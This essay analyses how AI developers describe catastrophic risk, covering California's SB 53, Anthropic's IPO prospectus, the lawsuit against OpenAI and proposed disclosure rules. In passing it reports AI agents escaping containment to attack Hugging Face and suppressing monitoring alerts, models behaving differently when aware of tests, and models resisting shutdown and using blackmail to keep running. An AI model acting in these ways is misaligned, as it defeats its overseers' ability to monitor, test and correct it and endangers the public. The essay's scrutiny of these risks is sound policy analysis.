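There is some evidence against the advertising explanation. Besides delaying its next training run, Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. It also bars a newly trained frontier model from helping with research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei called the training delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

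But outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start training in November, and a training delay doesn't reduce revenue at first. The hold on releases is a better sign, because customers would pay for those models now. OpenAI has also made sacrifices. It paused training of its most advanced models and dropped the release of a successor to GPT-6 Astra after poor safety test results. But by early December it had released GPT 6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* describes as the latest frontier model. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had supported Amodei's call. Those models may have been safe to release, but Google doesn't seem to have given up much by supporting the call.

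The promise to admit evaluators is easier to check than a promise to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let evaluators in. Mowshowitz considers this good but says it falls short of the employee-like access they promised because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The evaluators could settle whether it falls short by publishing a list of what they asked to see and what the companies refused.

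The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic's calls for regulation are meant to distract from other problems. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and his September essay highlighted hacking incidents, including Anthropic's own. A company trying to change the subject would have avoided both topics. Anthropic's draft bill does not cover fraud, but it would leave states free to deal with many other harms. How Anthropic responds when a state proposes rules on data centres or fraud that would cost it money will be stronger evidence.

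Anthropic's lobbying in Congress will soon test the capture explanation. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, so bills stricter than Anthropic's draft now have a better chance of passing. If Anthropic backs the FRONTIER Act's stronger powers, or a law that includes Amodei's waiting period and leaves state laws alone, it will have accepted real limits on its own business. If its lobbyists instead spend 2027 defending the override and the 50-person threshold, Amodei's essays will be a poor guide to what the company wants.

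## The Anthropic prospectus and California's ban on misleading risk statements

Dario Amodei faces no obvious legal penalty if he predicts in an essay what AI agents might do within a year and turns out to be wrong. But a misleading statement about AI risk can cost a company money in two settings. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has banned developers of the most advanced models from misleading people about catastrophic risk. Under US securities law, investors can sue a company that misleads them in its *prospectus*, the document that describes its business and risks to potential shareholders. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026.

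### What SB 53 forbids

California's SB 53, which appears in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids a frontier developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its own models, or about how it manages that risk. The ban isn't limited to published documents, so it covers interviews and private briefings as well as system cards. A second ban, which applies only to large frontier developers, covers misleading statements about whether a company follows its *frontier AI framework*, the safety plan that the law requires it to publish.

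A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in the law. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

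- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Most of what companies say about AI therefore falls outside the ban. A developer could falsely claim that its chatbot never makes teenagers dependent on it, or that nobody has lost a job because of its products, without breaking this part of the law. The ban also covers only statements about a developer's own models, so it probably doesn't apply to warnings that AI in general might destroy humanity, or to much of Amodei's September essay.

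The law exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so sincerity alone is not a defence. This makes the ban easier to enforce, because a court that can't tell what a spokesperson believed can still consider whether the company's own test results made the statement unreasonable. Legislators added the exemption by amendment, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

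### The $1 million penalty

The maximum penalty is now $1 million per violation. Under the act, only the state attorney general can sue over noncompliance (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), so a misled customer or legislator could only complain to the attorney general.

The act bans every frontier developer from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it penalizes only large ones for doing so, so a developer with revenue of $400 million could break the ban and owe nothing under the act.

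For the largest companies, $1 million is a small sum. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16,286 million, according to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026). That half-year had 181 days, so the company took in

16,286 / 181 ≈ $90 million a day,

or $1 million about every 16 minutes. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, and a claim repeated in a hundred posts and interviews might lead to a much larger total. Even so, the embarrassment of a lawsuit by the state would probably hurt a large developer more than the fine.

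### Does the ban reward silence?

The ban could make developers less candid about catastrophic risk. Even a careful blog post on the subject carries some legal risk, while a company that says nothing can't mislead anyone and so seems to face none.

Suppose a large developer runs three tests of whether its new model could help people build a biological weapon. In the first two, the model gives novices no useful help. In the third, trained biologists who use it plan a dangerous experiment in half the usual time. The company has at least three options:

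| What the company announces | Likely result under the ban |
|---|---|
| "Our tests show that this model does not help people build biological weapons." | A violation, because the third test contradicts it |
| "Novices got no useful help in two tests. In a third, trained biologists planned twice as fast." | No violation |
| Nothing | No violation |

The ban works well against the first announcement. Even if the press officer who wrote it had seen only two of the results and believed every word, a company that had all three could hardly argue that the statement was reasonable. The problem is the choice between the other two options, where a cautious lawyer might prefer silence because a critic could still dispute what counts as "useful" help.

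Another part of SB 53 mostly removes that choice when the company releases the model. A large frontier developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results no later than the release, or it can face the same penalty. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

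Developers can still stay silent in several cases. For models it uses only internally, a large developer sends summaries to a state office, normally every three months, and the public can't request them. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. The duty to publish covers only assessments that a company makes under its own framework, so the company could leave an alarming study by a separate research team unpublished. The objection is therefore fairly strong for blog posts, interviews and unreleased models, but weak for the system card of a new product.

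The ban applies to exaggeration too. If the developer in the example announced that its model could design a pandemic by itself, that would also be a false statement about catastrophic risk. Real cases would be less clear. In April, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity software flaws, which was more than it could firmly support at the time. The attorney general would first have to show that this was a statement about catastrophic risk. Anthropic could then cite the 198 reports its reviewers had checked as a reasonable basis for the claim.

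### Two complaints against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 to draw much notice came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the new model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place.

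OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report that accompanied the model. The dispute shows why it can be difficult to hold a company to a document it writes itself: vague wording leaves room for a reading under which the company complied. The good-faith exemption would not necessarily protect OpenAI, because it covers statements, and the law separately penalises large developers that fail to follow their frameworks.

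On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleged that the company "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Part of the case concerns what OpenAI told the public. Bonta says the company gave assurances that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out, according to *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* from CBS News. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

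Press accounts say the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and don't mention SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits illegal as well as fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle form part of such a case. But the older laws don't require a threat to more than 50 people, and they offer the attorney general more than a fine, which is all he can get under SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

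Bonta used OpenAI's candour as evidence against it. He noted that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps him argue that the attack was foreseeable. He also cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company lawyer might well advise researchers to publish less in response, but that would be risky too, because Bonta also complained that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations.

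New York was still considering its RAISE Act when California enacted SB 53, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The RAISE Act is now law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and its maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Both laws concern catastrophic harm, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broader power to act against deceptive business practices, which could include false claims about how safe a chatbot is for children. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The investigation, which is not a finding of wrongdoing, could cover claims that the state laws do not.

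### Why a prospectus lists so many risks

A *risk factor* is an entry in a prospectus that describes something that could lower the value of the shares. Companies have to disclose these risks before they sell shares to the public. If a prospectus contains a false statement about something important, or leaves out a fact that investors needed, those who lose money can sue without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

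| | SB 53 | Securities law on a prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests it mainly protects | The public's | Investors' |
| Harms it covers | Death, serious injury and property damage above the thresholds, but not a fall in share value | Anything important to the value of the shares |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | Investors and the federal securities regulator |
| An honest, reasonable mistake | Exempt | The company may still have to pay |
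| What the company may have to pay | Up to $1 million per violation | Investors' losses |

This gives companies a strong reason to mention every danger their lawyers can think of. Suppose the lawyers believe there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that omitting some remote danger will lead to a lawsuit that costs $5 billion. The expected cost of leaving it out is

0.0001 × $5,000,000,000 = $500,000,

while a paragraph about it costs perhaps a few thousand dollars. They will include the paragraph even if they think the danger is very unlikely. A risk factor's presence is therefore poor evidence of how worried the company is.

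Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public. Anthropic's list was still unusually long, filling 93 of 335 pages, or 28%. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had used about 38 of 277 pages on risks, or 14%, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

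The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that 80 of the 261 pages in a leaked draft were about potential risks from the technology. But many of those pages have little to do with dangerous AI. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes how the risk section also covers ordinary business problems, such as dependence on chips made in Taiwan and on cloud providers that compete with Anthropic.

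### What Anthropic told investors

Before the filing, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the company's lawyers would handle a risk factor like "we might cause the end of civilization". The State of AI, a commentary site, predicted that they would describe it in terms of regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability.

The prediction was about half right. Anthropic did use the word "existential", but with conditions, according to an Associated Press article on Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The filing discussed concerns that advanced AI systems pose such risks if developers don't build and run them with enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Elsewhere the lawyers did translate safety risks into business risks. For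 example, if Anthropic's models develop too fast for adequate safety measures, this could lead to more incidents, new regulation or damage to the company's reputation, any of which "could adversely affect our business".

Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays the danger down "quite a lot". Newspapers found the same filing alarming. Both reactions are understandable, because most headlines quoted a few striking words from a very long document, while Mowshowitz wanted it to treat extinction as seriously as Anthropic's leaders do elsewhere.

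The more useful admissions are about the limits of the company's checks. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that models may be aware of its tests, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". (Claude Opus 4, for instance, blackmailed far less often when it stated that it was in an evaluation.) Models sometimes also develop unexpected abilities in training, and Anthropic may not notice these until after release. In the public filing, the company added that:

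- it can't guarantee that it will correctly identify which abilities to restrict;
- someone could inadvertently disable its safeguards, and its checks on customers vary with how they get access;
- a model that helps to build its successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate";
- the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

These passages would help an official deciding how far to trust Anthropic's tests, and they are specific enough for an outside evaluator to examine. The lawyers may have included some out of caution, but the first problem appears in the company's own published experiments.

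A prospectus can also mislead by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle federal charges that it had told investors its users' data might be misused when it knew the data had been misused. Anthropic at least partly avoided this mistake. Its filing mentions the 2025 espionage campaign, according to NDTV Profit, and cites recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomous AI can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

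### Essays, sales claims and the cost of slowing down

Anthropic described the same subjects differently to different audiences.

| Subject | Essays and press statements | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents acting alone | Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm might be able to take over the internet | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| Safeguards | "Some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" | May prove inadequate, out of date or easy to get around |
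| AI that helps to build its successors | Amodei's first reason for slowing down | A "virtuous cycle" that could give Anthropic an advantage, as well as a risk |

The statements within each of the first two rows are compatible, because a frightening prediction and a vague warning can both be honest, and the best safeguards in an industry can still be too weak. But a customer who reads only about strong safeguards and an investor who reads only the risk factors would form very different impressions of the same product.

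The third row is harder to reconcile. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude can help build the next. Mowshowitz reads a stronger claim in the filing, that recursive self-improvement is the core business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. In September, Amodei had given the same process as a reason for the whole industry to take more time. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants everyone to slow down together but doesn't want to slow down alone. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company would bring in outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, but would adopt the rest of Amodei's plan only if they did too.

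Anthropic's later conduct was somewhat better. By the end of November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, it had announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Outsiders don't know when it decided on the delay. If it had already decided when it sold the shares, buyers would have had good reason to want to know.

The financial parts of the filing show why slowing down would be difficult. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so at that rate the agreements alone would take between two-thirds and nearly all of its revenue. The real payments may start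 low and rise later, but the company clearly expects to keep growing fast. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns in the filing that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

In its draft prospectus, Anthropic described its safety work as "resource-intensive" and wrote that the returns are unclear, but it didn't disclose what it spends on this work, according to *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company had reported the same month that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research during one sample week in July, though that week may not be typical. Readers would learn more about the company's priorities from regular figures for safety spending than from another page of warnings, because raising that spending just for show would be expensive.

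### Letters before the share sale

On 15 October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to delay the offering until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reports that the city's pension funds had about $7 million invested in the company, out of more than $325 billion. That is about 0.002% of their money, so a threat to sell would have put little financial pressure on Anthropic.

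In a letter made public on 28 October, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, warned that index funds would have to buy Anthropic's shares even if the price was too high. An index fund holds every company in a list, such as the largest American firms, and many Americans keep their retirement savings in such funds. Warren wrote that the companies that publish these lists had dropped their waiting periods for newly listed firms, so the shares would reach retirement accounts sooner. People who save this way don't choose the individual companies, so they have little chance to act on a risk factor in the prospectus, however honest it is.

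Warren asked Anthropic to answer ten questions by 3 November, including how it could justify a valuation near $2 trillion and what ties it had with partners such as Amazon and Broadcom. She also argued that a huge injection of public money would speed up the technology that Anthropic was warning about. On 18 November she said that the company "fails to answer for" the threat to retirement savings and the financial system, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*. It is unclear from her words whether Anthropic ignored the letter or sent a reply she found inadequate.

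The same day, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement called "MisAnthropic", with at least 80 signatories. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and wrote that it uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it weakens its safety pledges and lobbies for rules that suit it.

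Parts of this statement are easy to support. In February Anthropic had removed a commitment from its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Its draft federal bill would have overridden parts of state laws the company had once backed. Whether Anthropic is "safe" is a judgement, and it is unclear from the statement which developers, if any, would count as safe.

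One signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, also accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about self-improving AI in public while boasting to investors in private that it is their "competitive advantage", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The two messages do contrast, but Anthropic had already made much the same claim to investors publicly, in a filing three weeks earlier. Critics could compare the messages only because companies have to publish in a prospectus what they tell buyers.

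The company did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about any of the three criticisms. Legal caution may explain some of the silence, since securities rules limit what a company can say publicly around a share offering. Anthropic had announced its first, confidential draft in June in a few sentences that cited one of those rules. But Amodei published his September essay while that draft was under review, and Anthropic's chief lobbyist publicly defended the company's draft bill. So the company evidently could have answered criticism of its safety record.

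None of the criticism stopped the sale. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and trading began on 19 November.

### Why vague statements are safer

The threat of lawsuits gave Anthropic a reason to describe weaknesses that a launch announcement would normally leave out, but it gives companies much less reason to make commitments. Under SB 53, a large developer can be penalised for breaking a firm promise in its framework, but it can delete the promise as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. There is no evidence that the law prompted Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause, and competition is a more obvious explanation. But a company that wanted to limit its legal risk would write an ambiguous framework, like the one OpenAI used in its defence, and put any bold promises in a separate document.

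Vague claims are also safer under securities law. Judges often rule that a general boast, such as "we take safety seriously", is too vague for an investor to have relied on. Shareholders who wanted to sue over Anthropic's "safety branding" would have to identify a specific claim that was false when the company made it.

Neither law is well suited to extinction. Both measure most harm in money or by the number of victims in a single incident, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue. Courts can therefore punish a misleading statement about extinction only before the harm occurs, by comparing what the company said with what its own researchers had found.

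For that, the attorney general needs someone inside the company to come forward. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff who report violations, but it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A press officer who saw a manager delete a bad test result from an announcement would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

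## Proposed rules for publicity and outreach, tested on the cases

SB 53 and securities law don't cover most of what developers say about AI risk, so researchers and industry bodies have proposed voluntary rules. Nearly all of these proposals apply to research papers and test reports, but many of the failures in the cases occurred in blog posts, draft legislation and private dealings with officials.

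### Proposals since 2021

The non-profit coalition Partnership on AI published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in 2021 after two years of meetings, when OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was still a recent experiment. The paper recommended that researchers describe the possible harms of their work, that research leaders review those harms earlier and praise staff who identify them, and that conferences review risky papers separately. These norms deal with what other people might do with research. They mostly don't cover whether researchers report their results honestly and completely, which was the main problem in the later cases.

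*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, recommends that AI companies set up review boards of safety and security staff and keep sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. It points out that publishing a finding, unlike withholding it, cannot be undone. If an outsider could see the time-stamped records, they could also show what a company knew and when, which would help settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's economic research.

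The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own industry body. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing a biological test's research question, general method, main findings and limitations. Trusted experts and government agencies would also see detailed methods and descriptions of how an attack might unfold. Only the few people who need to act on specific weaknesses in a model would see them. The Forum is concerned about *attention hazards* as well as information hazards, meaning that a report might give someone the idea of misusing AI even if it contained no dangerous details. Its members have an obvious interest in a scheme that lets them withhold information, but many of the distinctions are sensible.

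*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) offers a more detailed checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) then compared the checklist with three developers' reports that predated it, to find where better reporting would help readers most.

In May 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, enforce something similar. Researchers submitting papers would list every claim that a powerful model is safe enough or has crossed a danger threshold, along with the evidence needed to check it. They would publish that evidence or, if it was too dangerous, show it to a confidential panel. If even the panel couldn't see it, they could mention the claim as background but not use it to justify releasing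 a model. This last provision is the best idea in the proposal, because it lets a company keep evidence secret but limits how it can use the claim.

However, the proposal has a large gap because NeurIPS can set conditions only for papers submitted to it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the blackmail study and the espionage campaign on its own website. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of their technical papers, but Anthropic's announcements did not need peer review to reach newspapers and legislators.

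*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes the broadest code. Its eight principles include reporting failures, disclosing conflicts of interest, matching claims to evidence and getting independent verification. The requirements grow with the stakes, so an early idea needs little more than a clear label, while a claim used to justify releasing a model must meet all eight.

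Some people who work on AI safety also advise companies to tell policymakers plainly how they think AI could go wrong, which dangerous abilities they track, and when they would want the government to step in. Governments could require some of this information instead of waiting for companies to volunteer it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on policymakers to establish reporting by frontier developers, and notes that market incentives alone failed to prevent some incidents that researchers had predicted for years.

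### Six candidate rules

These proposals and the cases suggest six rules:

1. When a developer announces a test result, it states the condition that most affects that result in the same headline or sentence.
2. Anyone who publishes research or policy advice on AI risk discloses employers, funders, shareholdings and privileged access, and says which conclusions could benefit them.
3. Before a safety study begins, the developer commits to publishing the main result by a set date, even if it is unfavourable.
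4. Before a developer uses a factual claim to influence policy, a qualified outsider examines the evidence.
5. A developer gives investors, officials and the public the same account of a risk and of what it wants done about it.
6. A developer corrects an error as prominently as it made the claim.

| Rule | Who proposes it | Case that met it | Case that did not | Cost | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
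| Conditions with the result | *STREAM (ChemBio)* and Vishwarupe and colleagues, for reports and papers | Highlights of the blackmail study, mostly | Announcement of Mythos Preview | A less striking headline | Some conditions would help attackers |
| Disclosure of interests | Navaie | *AI Security Priorities* | The 2024 policy article | A few paragraphs | Readers may dismiss sound work because of who wrote it |
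| Commitment to publish | Navaie | Project Glasswing's first update, in part | Meta's Project Mercury | Weeks of writing per study | Companies may stop looking for harms |
| Outside check before policy use | Navaie and Vishwarupe and colleagues, in related forms | The outside report on the Hugging Face attack | The espionage report | Weeks of work by scarce experts | Delay when a danger is urgent |
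| Same account for all audiences | Drawn from the cases | The prospectus on the espionage campaign | Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's September essay | Coordination between lawyers, lobbyists and press staff | Every statement may become as guarded as a prospectus |
| Prominent corrections | Navaie, in a weaker form | The espionage post's claim about speed, in part | The note added to the 2024 policy article | Little money, some embarrassment | Opponents may use an admission in court |

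### Putting the condition in the headline

A condition can be stated in a few words. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* introduced one of Anthropic's experiments on Claude as an "extreme stress test", so the audience had reason not to expect the same behaviour in ordinary use. In April 2026, Anthropic could have announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws "that it rated as serious", which would have been accurate and nearly as impressive.

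Choosing which condition to include is harder, since a company could mention a trivial one and leave out the one that matters. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require authors to state which version of the model they tested, in what environment, with what tools and safeguards, and how uncertain the result is. That works in a paper, but a headline has room for one condition at most. The best choice is the condition whose removal would change the result most, and a developer can identify it only by rerunning the test without each one. In the blackmail study, Anthropic ran the test without each of the two pressures, but did not run it with ethical options available to the model.

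Some conditions are dangerous to publish in full. The Frontier Model Forum would share techniques for bringing out a model's hidden abilities only with trusted experts, because attackers could copy them. But it suggests that a developer could still publish how many hours its staff spent using those techniques. Publishing the number of prompt revisions in the blackmail study would likewise not have helped criminals.

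### Interests, access and contracts

Under Navaie's code, researchers disclose privileged access as well as money. This would have been important for FrontierMath, where OpenAI's access to the problems mattered more than its funding. Epoch's contract with OpenAI shows that a disclosure rule for researchers must also bind funders, because otherwise a developer can use a confidentiality clause to prevent disclosure.

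The main objection is that disclosure encourages people to judge an argument by its author. It does, and a researcher with company ties may stay out of a policy debate to avoid this. A specific disclosure reduces the problem. For example, a sceptical reader of *AI Security Priorities* could examine the recommendations the paper flagged instead of rejecting the whole agenda.

Political donations by executives are harder to classify. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House's voluntary AI safety agreement on the company's behalf in September 2026. *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (Reuters, 2026) reported that he and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group opposed to rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The group was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI said the donation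 was personal, and the New York Times reported that the couple had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million.

Critics saw the donation as evidence that OpenAI's leaders only pretend to want regulation. But they could also want one light federal law, which is roughly what Leading the Future says it supports. Requiring executives' donations to match their employer's position would restrict their political freedom too much. It would be more reasonable to expect executives who speak for a company on regulation to disclose large gifts to groups that campaign on the same subject. The public could learn of this donation from federal election records, but Campaign Legal Center's total for the industry also includes gifts to groups that don't reveal their donors.

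### Committing to publish bad news

Anthropic promised a public report on Project Glasswing before it knew how the project would turn out. The first update included the unwelcome finding that the model had overrated the severity of many flaws. Anthropic met the rule only in part, because it had not specified in April which results it would publish and could have left this finding out.

The rule would be a major change for the field. Navaie scored eight influential safety papers, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, on a scale from 0 to 2. Every paper scored 0 on the principle that combines full reporting of failures, disclosure of interests and a way to correct errors. One author did most of the scoring and the sample was small, but it included some of the best-known papers in the field.

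The worry that companies would respond by not looking for harms has some support. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe allegations by four Meta staff members that the company's lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children who used its virtual reality products, to avoid trouble with regulators. The staff members also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. If a company avoids research because a damaging finding might leak, it would have even more reason to avoid research that it had promised to publish. A commitment to publish therefore needs to come with a duty to run certain tests, so that a company can't avoid bad findings by not testing.

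A company can also keep the promise but design a study that is unlikely to find anything bad. X, formerly Twitter, tested whether users' fact-checking notes reduced the spread of misleading posts. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, X measured sharing only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. Companies can try several designs in private before they register one, so a public register would reveal this only if it included trial runs.

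### Outside checks before a claim reaches legislators

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that an outside check can be quick enough to help legislators, who had no such help with the espionage report. The investigators published within about five weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, but the work took so much staff time and AI use that few organisations could do the same for every claim.

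Such checks also seem to be rare in published research. Navaie looked at ten papers on making AI behave as people intend and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could still be as high as 28%. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored "near zero" among the eight papers in the other sample, but this is too strong, because the published group scores average about 0.6 out of 2.

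Navaie suggests choosing some important claims for checking by lottery. Suppose evaluators check 10% of claims at random. A large developer that makes 20 claims in a year has a probability of

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

of facing at least one check, while a small developer that makes two has a probability of 19%. All of the large developer's claims would need to be ready for inspection, but the evaluators would examine only about two of them. A lottery also spares small companies most of the burden, which is a common concern about review requirements. Partnership on AI warned that an industry standard of extensive internal review could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage.

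Many of the most influential claims are predictions, which nobody can verify in advance. When critics accused Anthropic of "safety theater", Amodei told CBS News that some of its claims "just can be verified now" while others depend on the future. An outsider could not have confirmed his forecast that agents might take over the internet within a year, but could have examined any test results behind it and reported how far they supported it. The rule should also apply to reassuring claims, so a company that tells Congress its product has caused no job losses should have to show someone the data.

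### The same account for investors, officials and the public

No published code contains exactly this rule, though the advice to explain risks plainly to policymakers comes close. Anthropic followed the rule in some respects. Going by NDTV Profit's summary, the prospectus described the 2025 espionage campaign much as the public report had. The company also disclosed embarrassing research to investors. According to CBS News, it warned them that models could "resist shutdown" and even use "blackmail" to keep running.

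Anthropic's requests to government were less consistent, since its draft bill left out the slower pace that Amodei was urging in public. The company later explained that its ideas about pacing were too new to put into law. It could have published the draft and that explanation together.

Developers should give every audience the same estimate of how serious the danger is and make the same request about what to do, but the details they share can differ. Officials may need to know exactly how a model could help with a weapon, and publishing that would be reckless.

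The objection about guarded language is stronger. If a company must be able to defend every interview to its shareholders, lawyers will rewrite the interviews. The public would then hear that AI "could adversely affect our business" and learn less than it does from Amodei's essays. A better rule would let the language vary by audience and have the company explain any difference in substance when someone points it out.

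### Corrections that reach the same readers

Anthropic's visible correction to its espionage post reached people who read the post, but it would not have changed news stories that had already copied the wrong figure. A company that briefed reporters or officials on the original claim should therefore also send them the correction.

The note on the 2024 policy article was much less useful to readers, because it named no companies and appeared after Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. The authors' detailed list of ties came ten months after the article, too late for anyone who had relied on the article during the debate over the bill.

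Navaie proposes a public page where anyone can report an error and see the authors' response. This would make mistakes harder to ignore, but few people who read a headline will visit the page, so it can't replace a correction where the claim first appeared. Companies may fear that admitting an error will help someone sue them, and California's attorney general did use OpenAI's own disclosures against it. A law could reduce this fear by treating a prompt correction as evidence of good faith, without protecting a company that knew from the start that the claim was false.

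### Early warning and slow verification

The rules conflict most sharply over security flaws. A developer whose model finds a flaw in hospital software should warn the software's maker immediately. But an outside check might take a month and the repair longer, and any evidence published before the repair is finished could help an attacker.

Computer security has a partial solution called *coordinated disclosure*, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker before telling the public. The developer could send the maker full details on the first day and warn officials in general terms that a serious flaw may exist. Both messages should state that nobody has verified the finding. If the warning is wrong, the maker loses a few days of work, but a law based on a false claim could last for years, so the developer should wait for the outside check before using the flaw to argue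 for legislation.

This worked reasonably well for Mythos Preview, at least where maintainers had time to make repairs, but it could not have worked for GPT-2. Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, where there is no software company to notify because the weakness is in human perception. OpenAI had the same problem with realistic fake text, since it could warn only the public, which included potential abusers.

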